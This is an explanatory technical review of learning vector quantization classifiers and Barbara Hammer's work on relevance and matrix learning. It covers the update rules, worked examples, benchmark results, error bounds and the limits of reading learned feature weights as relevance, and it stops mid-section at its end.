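# Barbara Hammer's work on relevance and matrix learning in learning vector quantization

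## How does learning vector quantization work, and what did relevance learning add?

Learning vector quantization (LVQ) is a family of classification methods, which use labelled examples to learn how to assign new cases to known classes. An LVQ classifier stores a small number of typical points, called prototypes, each with a class label, and gives a new case the label of the nearest prototype. Teuvo Kohonen introduced the first version in the late 1980s and later added several variants. The field has stayed small but active. Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, counted 665 journal articles on LVQ up to November 2013.

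Barbara Hammer is a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, and Thomas Villmann is at the University of Applied Sciences Mittweida. In 2002 they published a version of learning vector quantization that learns both the prototypes and how much each feature should count in the distance calculation. This led to a later version that uses a full matrix of weights.

### Prototypes and how they move

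Each case is a list of n numbers, called features, so it can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. A prototype is a point in the same space. With Euclidean distance, the border between two neighbouring prototypes is the plane halfway between them, and the space is divided into cells, one per prototype. A class with an irregular shape needs several prototypes, and the user decides how many.

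Training consists of moving the prototypes. Kohonen's basic procedure, LVQ1, takes one training case x at a time and finds the nearest prototype w. If the two labels agree, the prototype moves a little towards the case, and if they differ, it moves away:

w ← w + ε(x − w) if the labels agree

w ← w − ε(x − w) if they differ

The learning rate ε is a number between 0 and 1. If ε = 0.1, a prototype at (0, 0) moves to (0.1, 0.5) in response to a case of the same class at (1, 5). After many passes through the data, the prototypes of each class tend to lie among the cases of that class and at some distance from cases of other classes.

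According to Nova and Estévez, LVQ2.1 became the most popular of Kohonen's early variants. It moves a prototype with the right label towards a training case and one with a wrong label away from it, but only when the case lies in a narrow window around the plane midway between the two prototypes. This concentrates learning on the border between classes, where the errors are. Kohonen's early rules were all heuristics that he did not derive from any quantity that training should reduce. In practice they converged slowly, depended on where the prototypes started and were sometimes unstable.

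### The trouble with plain distance

This scheme depends on the metric, the rule for computing the distance between a case and a prototype. Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences over all features and counts every feature equally. Suppose a clinic records height in millimetres and body temperature in degrees. Heights differ by hundreds and temperatures by two or three, so the nearest prototype will almost always be the one of similar height, whatever the disease. Rescaling the features fixes this, but features that have nothing to do with the classes still add their squared differences to every distance, and fifty of them can outweigh the two that matter.

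The usual remedy was to have experts pick and scale the features beforehand, or to rely on rules of thumb. Hammer and Villmann (2002), in *Generalized relevance learning vector quantization*, objected that this takes time and requires prior knowledge that people often lack. They acknowledge that Pregenzer, Pfurtscheller and Flotzinger had already proposed an automatic method in 1996, distinction sensitive LVQ, which added feature weights to one of Kohonen's variants and adjusted them with heuristic rules.

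### Relevance LVQ, 2001

Hammer's own first attempt came a year before the paper with Villmann, while Hammer was at the University of Osnabrück. Bojer, Hammer and colleagues (2001), in *Relevance determination in learning vector quantization*, replaced the squared Euclidean distance with a weighted one:

d(x, w) = λ₁(x₁ − w₁)² + λ₂(x₂ − w₂)² + … + λₙ(xₙ − wₙ)²

Each λᵢ is a relevance factor, a non-negative weight on one feature. All of them start at 1/n, which treats the features equally. For every training case the method, relevance LVQ or RLVQ, finds the nearest prototype under the current weights and then adjusts each factor:

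λᵢ ← max(λᵢ − α|xᵢ − wᵢ|, 0) if the labels agree

λᵢ ← λᵢ + α|xᵢ − wᵢ| if they differ

Here α is a second learning rate. Finally, the method divides all the factors by their sum so that they again add up to 1. After a correct decision, every factor shrinks before this division, but the factors shrink least for features on which the case and prototype are close, so the division gives those features a larger share of the total. After an error, every factor grows before the division, but the factors grow least for features on which the case resembled the wrong prototype, so those features lose share.

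Bojer and colleagues first tested the rule on artificial data, where they knew which features mattered. They drew three classes in a plane, each made of two clusters of 15 points, and trained six prototypes. Plain LVQ and RLVQ both classified 91% to 96% of the cases correctly. They then added eight more features. Four were copies of the first feature with increasing amounts of noise, and the other four were pure noise. LVQ's accuracy fell to between 81% and 89%, while RLVQ's stayed between 91% and 96%.

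The weighting therefore protected the classifier against useless features, but the weights are less clear-cut than the accuracy. RLVQ gave the ten features weights of 0.13, 0.12, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06, where equal weighting would have given each 0.10. The order is roughly right, and the paper reports that it barely changed between runs and allowed exactly the irrelevant features to be pruned. However, the seventh feature, which was pure noise, received slightly more weight than the sixth, the noisiest of the copies.

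RLVQ weighted the measurements far more unevenly on the iris data, a standard set of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each. It put 0.87 to 0.89 of the weight on the fourth measurement and very little on the other three. Accuracy did not change when Bojer and colleagues removed those three. RLVQ was no more accurate than plain LVQ (0.95 against 0.96 on test data), but it needed only one measurement instead of four.

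The method had difficulty when the classes overlapped. On overlapping clusters with the same eight features added, plain LVQ reached an accuracy of only 0.56 to 0.70. The RLVQ variant that learns prototypes and weights together from the start usually reached 0.77 to 0.85. But in about a quarter of the runs, its accuracy collapsed to about 0.3, roughly chance level for three classes, with almost all the weight on the first feature. Training ordinary LVQ to convergence before switching on the weight updates avoided the collapse and gave 0.79 to 0.86. However, the weights from a typical run of this variant were nearly equal, with 0.10 for each of two pure noise features and 0.09 for each of three of the four noisy copies.

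Bojer and colleagues offered a partial explanation. If the prototypes are held fixed, a case is classified correctly when λ₁z₁ + … + λₙzₙ is greater than zero, where zᵢ is the squared difference between the case and the wrong prototype on feature i, minus the squared difference between the case and the right one. Finding non-negative weights λᵢ that satisfy this condition for as many cases as possible is the training problem of the perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks. If some set of weights satisfies it for every case, an algorithm can find such weights in polynomial time. If the classes overlap or the data are noisy, the problem is NP-hard, so a simple update rule can't be expected to find the best weights reliably. RLVQ also differs slightly from the perceptron rule, because it uses absolute differences where the perceptron derivation gives squared ones, and it looks only at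 the nearest prototype instead of comparing a right one with a wrong one. The paper did not prove that the procedure converges, even for clean data.

### A cost function for prototypes and weights

What RLVQ lacked was a stated quantity for training to reduce. Atsushi Sato and Keiji Yamada had supplied one for LVQ without feature weights in the mid-1990s, in a version called generalized LVQ (GLVQ). For one training case, let d⁺ be the squared distance to the nearest prototype with the correct label and d⁻ the squared distance to the nearest prototype with any other label. GLVQ computes

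μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

The value μ is negative exactly when the classifier labels the case correctly. The numerator measures how clearly the case is right or wrong, and the denominator keeps μ between −1 and 1, so that a case far from every prototype does not dominate the total. Training lowers the sum of Φ(μ) over all training cases, where Φ is an increasing function, either the identity or an S-shaped curve. This pushes cases towards the correct side of the border and, once there, further away from it.

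Hammer and Villmann put the weighted distance into this cost. The result is generalized relevance LVQ, or GRLVQ. They had presented an early form of the idea at a conference, in Hammer and Villmann's *Estimating Relevant Input Dimensions for Self-organizing Algorithms* (2001). Once the cost is fixed, the update rules follow from calculus, because training only has to move each parameter a small step in the direction in which the cost falls. By the quotient rule, μ changes with the two distances as follows:

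∂μ/∂d⁺ = 2d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻)², written a⁺ below

∂μ/∂d⁻ = −2d⁺ / (d⁺ + d⁻)², written −a⁻ below

The weighted distance changes with the i-th coordinate of a prototype at the rate −2λᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ), and with the i-th relevance factor at the rate (xᵢ − wᵢ)². Multiplying these together and stepping downhill gives three updates for each case:

w⁺ᵢ ← w⁺ᵢ + 2ε Φ′(μ) a⁺ λᵢ (xᵢ − w⁺ᵢ)

w⁻ᵢ ← w⁻ᵢ − 2ε Φ′(μ) a⁻ λᵢ (xᵢ − w⁻ᵢ)

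λᵢ ← λᵢ − η Φ′(μ) [a⁺(xᵢ − w⁺ᵢ)² − a⁻(xᵢ − w⁻ᵢ)²]

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the nearest correct and nearest wrong prototypes, Φ′ is the slope of Φ, and η is the learning rate for the weights. The last line has a leading minus sign that is missing from the general metric update in *Matrix Learning in Learning Vector Quantization* (Biehl, Hammer and Schneider, 2006). Taken literally, the printed version would increase the cost. *Regularization in Relevance Learning Vector Quantization Using l1-Norms* (Riedel, Rossi and colleagues, 2013) gives the formulas with the correct signs for descent.

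The method still moves the correct prototype toward the case and the wrong one away, as Kohonen's did, but the step sizes now depend on the case's distances to both. The relevance update compares the case with the same two prototypes on each feature. A difference from the wrong prototype raises that feature's factor, and a difference from the correct one lowers it. After each step, the method sets any negative factor to zero and divides all the factors by their sum. This division keeps the factors from shrinking to zero or growing without limit. It doesn't change any decision, because multiplying all the factors by the same constant leaves μ unchanged.

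An explicit cost function also allows the method to be trained in different ways. *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, from the documentation of the Python implementation sklearn-lvq, describes minimizing the same function with a general-purpose optimizer that works on the whole training set at once.

### One case worked through

Take a case x = (1, 5), a correct prototype at (0, 0) and a wrong prototype at (4, 5). The squared differences to the correct prototype are 1 on the first feature and 25 on the second. To the wrong prototype they are 9 and 0. With both relevance factors at 0.5,

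d⁺ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 25 = 13

d⁻ = 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5

The wrong prototype is nearer, so the classifier mislabels the case, and μ = 8.5/17.5, or about 0.49. The second feature causes the error, because on that feature the case has the same value as the wrong prototype and is far from the right one.

The two factors in the updates are a⁺ = 9/306.25, about 0.029, and a⁻ = 26/306.25, about 0.085. With Φ as the identity, the slope of the cost is (9 − 234)/306.25 = −0.73 for the first relevance factor and (225 − 0)/306.25 = +0.73 for the second. Stepping downhill therefore raises λ₁ and lowers λ₂. Since the two factors add up to 1, the case becomes correct when

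λ₁ + 25(1 − λ₁) < 9λ₁

and that holds once λ₁ exceeds 25/33, or about 0.76. With the prototypes held still and a learning rate of 0.1, repeated updates take λ₁ from 0.50 to 0.57, then 0.66, then 0.78. The third step corrects the error, with d⁺ now at 6.3 and d⁻ at 7.0.

In real training the prototypes would also move, the correct one towards (1, 5) and the wrong one away from the case along the first axis. If the training set held only this case, further updates would reduce λ₂ to zero. Other cases, in which the second feature does separate the classes, push λ₂ up, so the final factors are a compromise among all the cases.

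### How GRLVQ performed

Hammer and Villmann tested GRLVQ on the artificial data sets from the RLVQ paper, to compare the two methods directly, and on the iris data. They reported that RLVQ gives worse and unstable results on noisy real-life data. They presented GRLVQ as the robust replacement, with updates that are just as easy to understand and little extra computation over GLVQ.

Hammer and Villmann's large test used a satellite image of about 3 million points, mainly to find how many dimensions the data needed. They claim that users can prune features with small relevance factors. The user drops features in order, starting with the smallest factor, until a quality measure such as the error changes markedly. The number of features left is an estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension. This estimate was comparable to those from two established methods: the growing self-organizing map, a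 network that extends its own grid of units to fit the data, and Grassberger–Procaccia analysis, which infers a dimension from the distances between pairs of points. The agreement supports the pruning idea, but it is little evidence of how accurately GRLVQ labels the image, because neither of the other methods is a classifier.

Better evidence on pruning came from a doctoral thesis outside the group, though Villmann was on its committee. In *A Neural Relevance Model for Feature Extraction from Hyperspectral Images*, written at Rice University, Mendenhall (2006) applied GRLVQ to an image with 194 spectral bands and 23 classes of ground cover. Mendenhall then gave a separate classifier only the bands that relevance learning had selected. It performed at least as well as it had with all 194, so the selected bands carried information that other methods could use too.

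The same thesis found two major deficiencies in the GRLVQ algorithm. One is that prototypes can diverge, even though the algorithm has a cost function. Nothing inherently limits how far repulsion can push a prototype, and when one class has far more training cases than another, the smaller class's prototypes may be repelled more often than attracted. Mendenhall's improved version restricts the updates to prevent divergence and also makes better use of the available prototypes. It converged faster and classified more accurately than the original, and its advantage grew with the number of features and classes.

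Pruning is also less automatic than the 2002 paper suggests. Riedel and colleagues, including Villmann, observed that GRLVQ often leaves small but non-zero factors across large parts of the profile, especially in data with very many features, so the user has to choose a cutoff. On infrared spectra from five types of coffee, with 200 bands per spectrum, GRLVQ reached 83.96% accuracy with its full profile. They then added a penalty on the sum of the factors and gradually increased it, which pushed the factors of more and more bands towards zero while accuracy held up through much of the increase. Brinkrolf and Hammer (2020) later proposed another penalty for the same purpose in *Sparse Metric Learning in Prototype-based Classification*.

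Theory also suggests that GRLVQ can cope with many features. In *On the generalization ability of GRLVQ networks*, Hammer, Strickert and Villmann (2005) proved a bound on the classifier's error on unseen cases. The bound depends on the margin, the amount by which d⁻ exceeds d⁺, and not on the number of features. Since d⁺ − d⁻ is the numerator of μ, training on the GLVQ cost function works directly towards a larger margin. Such a bound limits the error with high probability, but does not predict the error on a particular data set.

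GRLVQ can only stretch or shrink the space along the feature axes. If two classes differ in the sum of two measurements, or in the gap between them, a single weight per feature cannot express that directly. The full relevance matrix of 2006 removed this restriction.

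## How does matrix learning extend the method, and what does it cost?

Hammer, by then at Clausthal University of Technology, developed the full relevance matrix with Michael Biehl, a machine learning researcher who had trained as a theoretical physicist, and Biehl's doctoral student Petra Schneider, both at the University of Groningen. The method, generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ), first appeared in the 2006 technical report by Biehl and colleagues. Schneider, Biehl and Hammer then published a short conference paper, *Relevance Matrices in LVQ* (2007), and a journal article, *Adaptive relevance matrices in learning vector quantization* (2009). Matrix learning also became the core of Schneider's thesis, *Advanced methods for prototype-based classification* (2010).

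### What a weight per feature misses

Suppose a blood test measures two substances, A and B. In healthy people both average 5, and someone with more A also has more B. A disease raises A by 2 and does not change B. The gap between A and B then indicates the disease, while neither value is much use alone if healthy people vary a lot.

In an example with two features, A and B, the healthy prototype is at (5, 5) and the disease prototype is at (7, 5), the averages of their classes. A healthy person with both values at 8 differs from the healthy prototype by 3 on each feature, and from the disease prototype by 1 on A and 3 on B. With one relevance factor per feature, the distances are 9λ₁ + 9λ₂ and λ₁ + 9λ₂. The disease prototype is nearer whenever λ₁ is positive, and the two tie if λ₁ is zero, so no choice of relevance factors classifies this person correctly. Moving the prototypes could fix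 this, but they would no longer be the class averages.

GMLVQ replaces the weighted sum with

d(w, x) = (x − w)ᵀ Λ (x − w)

where Λ is the relevance matrix, a square table with one row and one column per feature. For two features, writing z for x − w, this is

d = Λ₁₁z₁² + Λ₂₂z₂² + 2Λ₁₂z₁z₂

The diagonal entries weight the squared differences, as the relevance factors did in GRLVQ. The off-diagonal entry weights the product of the two differences, a term GRLVQ lacked. If Λ₁₁ and Λ₂₂ are 0.5 and Λ₁₂ is −0.5, the distance becomes 0.5(z₁ − z₂)² and depends only on the gap between z₁ and z₂. The healthy person is now at distance 0 from the healthy prototype and 0.5 × (1 − 3)² = 2 from the other.

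Not every matrix gives a usable distance. If Λ₁₂ were −1 in this example, a case with z = (1, 1) would have a distance of −1. GMLVQ rules this out by learning a second matrix, Ω, and setting Λ = ΩᵀΩ. Then

d(w, x) = (x − w)ᵀ ΩᵀΩ (x − w) = |Ω(x − w)|²

and a squared length is never negative. The formula also shows what the metric amounts to. Ω is a linear transformation, which can rotate, stretch and flatten the space, and GMLVQ uses plain Euclidean distance after applying it to the data and the prototypes.

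The 2006 report overstated its novelty by claiming that nobody had yet proposed such a metric for supervised classification. The 2007 paper acknowledged earlier nearest-neighbour classifiers and clustering methods with adaptive metrics, some of them using full matrices. The new part was building such a metric into LVQ and its cost function.

### Training the matrix

The quantity to minimize is still the GLVQ cost, with the new distance in it. The derivative of d with respect to Ω is 2Ωzzᵀ, where zzᵀ is the table of all products zᵢzⱼ. With z⁺ = x − w⁺ and z⁻ = x − w⁻ for the nearest correct and nearest wrong prototypes, and a⁺ and a⁻ as before, the update is

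Ω ← Ω − 2η Φ′(μ) [a⁺ Ωz⁺(z⁺)ᵀ − a⁻ Ωz⁻(z⁻)ᵀ]

The first term in the bracket shrinks the distance to the correct prototype, and the second stretches the distance to the wrong one. The prototypes move as in GRLVQ, except that Λ(x − w) replaces the separately weighted differences.

After each step, the method divides every entry of Ω by the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This makes the diagonal entries of Λ add up to 1, as the relevance factors did. Any relevance matrix can be broken down into perpendicular directions in feature space, each weighted by an eigenvalue. These eigenvalues also add up to 1, because their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries (the trace).

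The 2006 version kept Ω symmetric, which halved the computation. Later versions let its entries vary freely.

Computing one distance or updating Ω takes a number of operations proportional to n², where n is the number of features. For the 194-band image in Mendenhall's thesis, GRLVQ learns 194 weights, while a full matrix has 37,636 entries. Biehl and colleagues pointed out that this still takes less computation than comparable clustering methods, which invert a matrix at every step, but they conceded that the load becomes large for data with many features. They suggested using prior knowledge to leave entries out. In a spectrum, correlations are likely only between neighbouring bands, so a matrix with non-zero entries only near the diagonal may be enough, and the number of operations then grows linearly with n. Schneider, Schleif and colleagues (2008) used these band matrices for spectral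 data from food chemistry and satellite images.

### A matrix for each prototype

Using one matrix for the whole space can change the tilt of the border between two prototypes, but the border remains flat. It consists of the points where the two distances are equal, and when they are set equal, the term xᵀΛx cancels, leaving only terms linear in x.

In localized GMLVQ (LGMLVQ), each prototype has its own matrix. The quadratic terms no longer cancel, so the borders become curved, and the cell around a prototype need not be convex. A prototype can then fit a class stretched in one direction while its neighbour fits a class stretched in another. This flexibility requires learning an n × n matrix for each prototype. The rescaling step can also change decisions, because rescaling one prototype's matrix alone moves that prototype's borders, whereas multiplying a shared matrix by a constant has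 no effect on decisions.

### The 2006 experiments

Biehl and colleagues designed their first test to require this flexibility. They drew two cigar-shaped clusters in a plane, one per class, and rotated them 45 and 30 degrees in opposite directions so that they crossed. Each class had 300 training cases, 600 test cases and one prototype. Training adjusted only the prototypes for the first 500 passes through the data, before the metric began to change.

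The second test used a public image segmentation benchmark. Each case describes a patch of 3 × 3 pixels from an outdoor photograph, and the classifier labels it as brick, sky, foliage, cement, window, path or grass. Dropping three nearly constant features left 16. Each class had 30 training cases, 300 test cases and, as before, one prototype. The comparison included LGRLVQ, a version of GRLVQ with separate relevance factors for each prototype.

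| Method | Metric | Crossing clusters, test accuracy | Image segmentation, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | Euclidean | 71.83% | 79.05% |
| GRLVQ | one weight per feature | 72.33% | 84.52% |
| GMLVQ | one matrix | 77.83% | 87.86% |
| LGRLVQ | weights per prototype | 78.00% | 89.05% |
| LGMLVQ | matrix per prototype | 90.75% | 94.29% |

Feature weights hardly help on the crossing clusters, since neither axis matters more than the other. A single matrix adds about six points, and local matrices add another thirteen. But LGRLVQ slightly outperformed GMLVQ on both data sets with a similar number of metric parameters (112 against 136 on the images), so on these data a separate metric for each class helped at least as much as a full matrix. The large gains came from giving each class its own full matrix.

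LGMLVQ showed less sign of overfitting than plain GLVQ, even though it had 952 independent matrix entries to fit to only 210 training images. Its accuracy on the training images was 96.19%, about two points above its test accuracy, while the gap for GLVQ was more than three points.

These are single percentages without error bars, and the only comparisons were with other versions of LVQ. The 2009 article also tested the recognition of splice sites in the DNA of the worm *C. elegans*. Splice sites are the points where a cell cuts non-coding stretches out of a gene's transcript. Schneider concluded from the experiments in the thesis that matrix learning clearly improves accuracy over Euclidean and weighted Euclidean distance, especially with local matrices on problems with many classes.

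### What the error bound guarantees

Biehl and colleagues also proved a bound on the error on unseen cases. Hammer, Strickert and Villmann had done this for GRLVQ in 2005, but their proof did not cover a full matrix that changes during training. The new bound applies to LGMLVQ with two classes. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ margin error + O( P²(B³ + √ln(1/δ)) / (ρ√m) + √(ln(1/δ)/m) )

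P is the number of prototypes, m is the number of training cases, and B is the length of the longest input vector. ρ is a threshold on the margin, d⁻ − d⁺. The margin error counts each misclassified training case as 1 and each correct case with a margin below ρ as a fraction that grows as the margin shrinks. The O(…) notation omits a constant.

The bound implies that a classifier will probably do well on new cases from the same source if it gets most training cases right by a clear margin, has few prototypes and was trained on many cases. The bound does not include the number of features, because the trace rule caps the total weight in each matrix however many entries it has.

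Extra features can still weaken the bound. If a user standardizes every feature, as is usual, a typical case with n features has a length of about √n. A hundred times as many features then make B ten times larger and B³ a thousand times larger, so the bound gets worse unless the margins grow to match. The bound is also loose. With seven prototypes and 210 training cases, as in the image experiment, P²/√m is already about 3.4, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even so, the bound helps explain why a large matrix need not overfit.

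### Why the matrix collapses

Biehl and colleagues report the two local matrices for the crossing clusters. The matrix for the first class has 0.52 and 0.48 on the diagonal and −0.50 off it, almost exactly the matrix from the blood-test example. Both local matrices put nearly all their weight on a single direction. These directions lie 44 and 32 degrees from the first axis, close to the 45 and 30 degrees by which the clusters were rotated. The distance to each prototype therefore depends almost entirely on position across its elongated cluster, rather than along it.

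Such a collapse is typical, and Biehl, Hammer and colleagues (2009) explained why in *Stationarity of Matrix Relevance Learning Vector Quantization* for a simpler rule that adds local matrices to Kohonen's LVQ1. They assumed that the prototypes have stopped moving and that no case switches from one prototype to another. For a given prototype, C is the average of zzᵀ over all the cases assigned to it, where cases with the prototype's own label count as positive and the others as negative. On average, each update multiplies Ω by I − ηC, where I is the identity matrix, and then rescales it.

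Repeating these two operations is a standard numerical method for finding a dominant eigenvector, and it ends with all the weight on the direction in which C is smallest. Suppose a prototype is at the center of a cluster of its own class, with a variance of 0.25 across the cluster's width and 9 along its length. With η = 0.01, each step multiplies the part of Ω that acts across the width by 0.9975 and the part that acts along the length by 0.91. After 50 steps from an equal start, the long direction has about one ten-thousandth of the weight of the short one in Λ, leaving nearly all the weight on the direction in which members of the class differ least. If the cluster also contains cases from other classes, the result is a compromise between keeping the prototype's own class close and pushing the others away.

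The proof does not cover GMLVQ, whose updates come from a cost function and involve two prototypes at a time, but experiments with GMLVQ show the same behaviour. The proof also does not make it possible to compute the final matrix in advance, because C depends on where the prototypes end up. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different matrices.

The collapse is also useful, because a matrix with one surviving direction has on the order of n free parameters instead of n². This helps explain why LGMLVQ did not memorize the 210 images.

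Collapse to a single direction does harm when that direction is not enough to separate the classes. Schneider, Bunte and colleagues (2010), in *Regularization in Matrix Relevance Learning*, call this oversimplification. In some runs the error on training and test data rose together as the matrix collapsed, so this was not overfitting. Training continues anyway because the GLVQ cost function favors wide margins, and its minimum need not be the point with the fewest errors. Schneider and colleagues found feature weights more prone to this than matrices, because GRLVQ can only select one of the original features, while GMLVQ can select any combination of them.

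Collapse can also make training unstable. On crossing clusters like those of 2006, local matrices flattened the data so thoroughly that cases in the overlap were almost zero distance from both prototypes. The factors a⁺ and a⁻ have the squared sum of the two distances in the denominator, so if both distances shrink a hundredfold, the factors grow a hundredfold. These few cases made the prototypes and matrices jump, and the error rate spiked.

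### The log-determinant penalty

To keep the matrix from collapsing, Schneider and colleagues subtracted a multiple of ln det(ΩΩᵀ) from the loss function. For a square Ω, this determinant is the product of the eigenvalues of Λ. Since the eigenvalues add up to 1, their product is largest when they are all equal and zero if any of them is zero. With two directions, eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5 give a logarithm of −1.4, 0.9 and 0.1 give −2.4, and 0.99 and 0.01 give −4.6. The penalty grows without limit as any eigenvalue approaches zero, which prevents the collapse.

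In the 2009 analysis of the simplified rule, the penalty gives direction k a weight of ν/(cₖ − κ), where ν is the strength of the penalty, cₖ is the eigenvalue of C in that direction, and κ is a number that makes the weights add up to 1. With a small ν, one direction still dominates and the others keep a little weight. With a very large ν, all the weights become equal and the metric becomes Euclidean distance again.

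The strength of the penalty matters. On the crossing clusters, a weak penalty removed the spikes and LGMLVQ settled at an error of 9%, while a stronger one raised the error to 13%. LGMLVQ without a penalty had reached 9.25% on similar data in 2006, so the penalty improved stability more than accuracy.

Schneider and colleagues also tested a diabetes benchmark with eight measurements for each of 768 women of Pima heritage, averaging over 30 random splits into training and validation cases. Without a penalty, both methods quickly came to rely on a single feature or direction. For GRLVQ it was blood glucose, which makes medical sense. At the best penalty strength, the validation error was 25.2% for GRLVQ and 23.4% for GMLVQ, compared with 34.9% for always guessing the larger class. Published error rates for support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, ranged from 19.3% to 27.2%. The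 penalty improved GMLVQ only slightly, and a penalty even a little too strong made GRLVQ worse than its unpenalized version. The reported errors are also somewhat optimistic, because the same validation cases were used to choose the best penalty strength.

On two other benchmarks, the penalty's effect depended on whether the matrices were overfitting or oversimplifying without it. On 214 samples of glass, it helped local matrices most, because they had been overfitting the training sample. On 20,000 images of capital letters, local matrices showed no sign of either problem and reached an error of 12%, which the penalty did not improve.

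The penalty also adds computation. Its gradient contains the inverse of Ω, so every update needs the kind of matrix inversion that the 2006 method avoided. Schneider and colleagues expected this to become a problem for data with very many features, and suggested updating an approximate inverse instead.

### Fewer directions from the start

If training tends to keep only a few directions, the user can fix their number, M, in advance. Ω then has M rows instead of n, and Λ has at most M directions with non-zero weight. Applying Ω to a case takes on the order of Mn operations instead of n². Bunte, Schneider and colleagues (2012), in *Limited Rank Matrix Learning, discriminative dimension reduction and visualization*, recommend this for data with very many features and for users who already have an idea of how many dimensions the problem needs.

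Setting M, the number of directions, too low loses information. On the glass data, GMLVQ with two directions had an error of about 41%, and allowing more directions reduced it to 38.1% and then 37.2%. But on the diabetes data, two directions did as well as all eight, with an error of 23.3% at the best penalty strength.

When M is 2 or 3, the transformed cases can be plotted directly. Bunte and colleagues' *Discriminative Visualization by Limited Rank Matrix Learning* (2008) selects the plane by classification performance, so the plot shows the data as the classifier uses it. The usual way to plot high-dimensional data is to reduce the dimensions first and bring in the class labels afterwards. Collapse makes a plot less useful even when it does not hurt accuracy. Schneider and colleagues' plot of the diabetes data shrank to a line without the penalty, but adding it spread the cases across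 both dimensions and made the two classes visible.

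## Why are these classifiers called interpretable, and can their weights be trusted?

In the 2006 report, Biehl and colleagues called LVQ classifiers "human understandable", unlike feedforward neural networks and support vector machines, because each case gets the class of its closest prototype. If each patient is described by 32 hormone measurements, so is each prototype, and a doctor can read it as if it were a patient. Hammer, Mokbel and colleagues likewise wrote in *Prototype-based classification of dissimilarity data* (2011) that experts in a field can inspect the prototypes directly, which sets these models apart from many black-box algorithms.

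The relevance profile can also be read directly. Biehl and colleagues interpret it as each feature's contribution to the classification. In their image test, for example, the matrices for brick and window emphasize the features that describe color.

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2020), in *Locally Adaptive Nearest Neighbors*, describe a range from "intuitive prototype-based classifiers" to the "mostly opaque black-box models found in deep learning". A user can explain a prototype classifier's decision by showing a typical member of the class, but needs a separate method to explain a deep network's decision afterwards.

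Andreas Backhaus and Udo Seiffert proposed that an interpretable model should meet three criteria. It should select features, provide typical data points for each class, and have parameters that directly encode the decision boundary. Ghosh, Tino and Bunte (2020), in *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models*, note that support vector machines meet only the third. GLVQ's prototypes can serve as the typical points, and GRLVQ's relevance factors add feature selection. Meeting the criteria shows only that a model has these parts, not that users will draw correct conclusions from them.

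People can read these numbers, but it is less clear whether training could just as well have produced different ones, or whether a feature with a large weight matters to the disease or whatever else the classes represent.

### Are the prototypes typical?

Hammer, Nebel and colleagues (2014) qualified the claim about prototypes in *Generative versus Discriminative Prototype Based Classification*, showing that GLVQ and a related modern method do not explicitly optimize for representative prototypes. The GLVQ cost function depends only on the relative distances to prototypes of the right and wrong classes, so a prototype can be unrepresentative and still have a low cost if it classifies well.

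Once the relevance matrix Λ has collapsed to a single direction, moving a prototype perpendicular to that direction changes no distances or decisions. Training also stops moving the prototype in those perpendicular directions, because Λ multiplies each update. Many of the values an expert reads off the prototype may then be left over from earlier in training. They may still be typical of the class, but the classifier's accuracy is not evidence that they are.

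Some extensions of LVQ lack readable prototypes. Hofmann and Hammer (2013), in *Sparse approximations for kernel learning vector quantization*, observed that versions built on similarities between cases classify very well but no longer represent the solution by a few characteristic prototypes, and proposed approximations to restore such a representation.

### The mushroom that never varied

The first warning about the weights came in the paper that introduced relevance learning. Bojer and colleagues trained RLVQ to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, using 8,124 examples. They turned 22 attributes into 117 yes-or-no features. In every run, feature 83 was among the few with a weight above 0.1, more than eleven times what it would have if all features were weighted equally. Feature 83 has the same value for every mushroom in the data, so it cannot help separate the classes.

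RLVQ's update rule causes this. After a correct decision, it shifts weight toward the features on which the case and the prototype agree. They always agree on a constant feature, so its share of the total weight grows with every correct decision. Some of the other highly weighted features matched ones that an earlier study had found useful, but the profile did not distinguish them from feature 83.

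GRLVQ's cost function does not fully solve the problem. If all cases and prototypes have the same value on a feature, that feature adds zero to every distance, so its weight does not affect the cost. A user can easily find and delete a constant feature, but features that vary and repeat each other are harder to deal with.

### One mapping, many weights

Suppose a data set contains the same measurement twice, and a case differs from a prototype by an amount a on both copies. If the relevance matrix has been reduced to one direction, with weights ω₁ and ω₂ on the two copies, the distance is (ω₁a + ω₂a)². Users read the diagonal of the matrix, ω₁² and ω₂², as the relevance profile.

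| Weights (ω₁, ω₂) | Mapped difference | Diagonal relevances | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | a | (0.64, 0.04) | (0.94, 0.06) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | a | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0, 1) | a | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (3, −2) | a | (9, 4) | (0.69, 0.31) |

All four rows give the same distances and therefore the same decisions. A user who saw only the first row would conclude that the first copy matters and the second hardly does, while the third row suggests the opposite.

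Useless features can also look important. If one useful feature has a weight of 1 and two identical noise features have weights of 5 and −5, the noise cancels and only the useful feature affects the distance. But the rescaled relevances are 0.02 for the useful feature and 0.49 for each noise feature. Frénay, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) warn in *Valid interpretation of feature relevance for linear data mappings* that reading weights as relevance "easily marks irrelevant features as relevant or vice versa".

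Such weights can come from the starting point. GMLVQ often begins with a random Ω, and each update changes Ω only along the differences between cases and prototypes. If these differences have no component in some direction, training only rescales the random weights there. Data with more features than cases always have such directions. Thirty spectra with 256 channels each can vary in at most 30 directions, so the weights are arbitrary in at least 226.

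### Removing directions without data

Strickert and Seifert (2012), in *Posterior regularization and attribute assessment of under-determined linear mappings*, showed how much a linear model's weights can change while its predictions stay nearly the same. They took an ordinary least-squares model that predicts the alcohol content of wine from 256-channel infrared spectra, and looked for the smallest weights that would give nearly the same predictions. The sum of the squared weights fell from about 129,000 to about 1,000, and a wildly fluctuating weight profile became smooth. The correlation between predicted and true alcohol content on new samples barely changed, from 0.990 to 0.995.

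Strickert, Hammer and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization and improved interpretation of linear data mappings and adaptive distance measures*, worked out which changes to the weights leave the mapping of a given data set unchanged. Two sets of weights are equivalent if they differ only along directions in which the data do not vary. Their remedy is to remove those directions:

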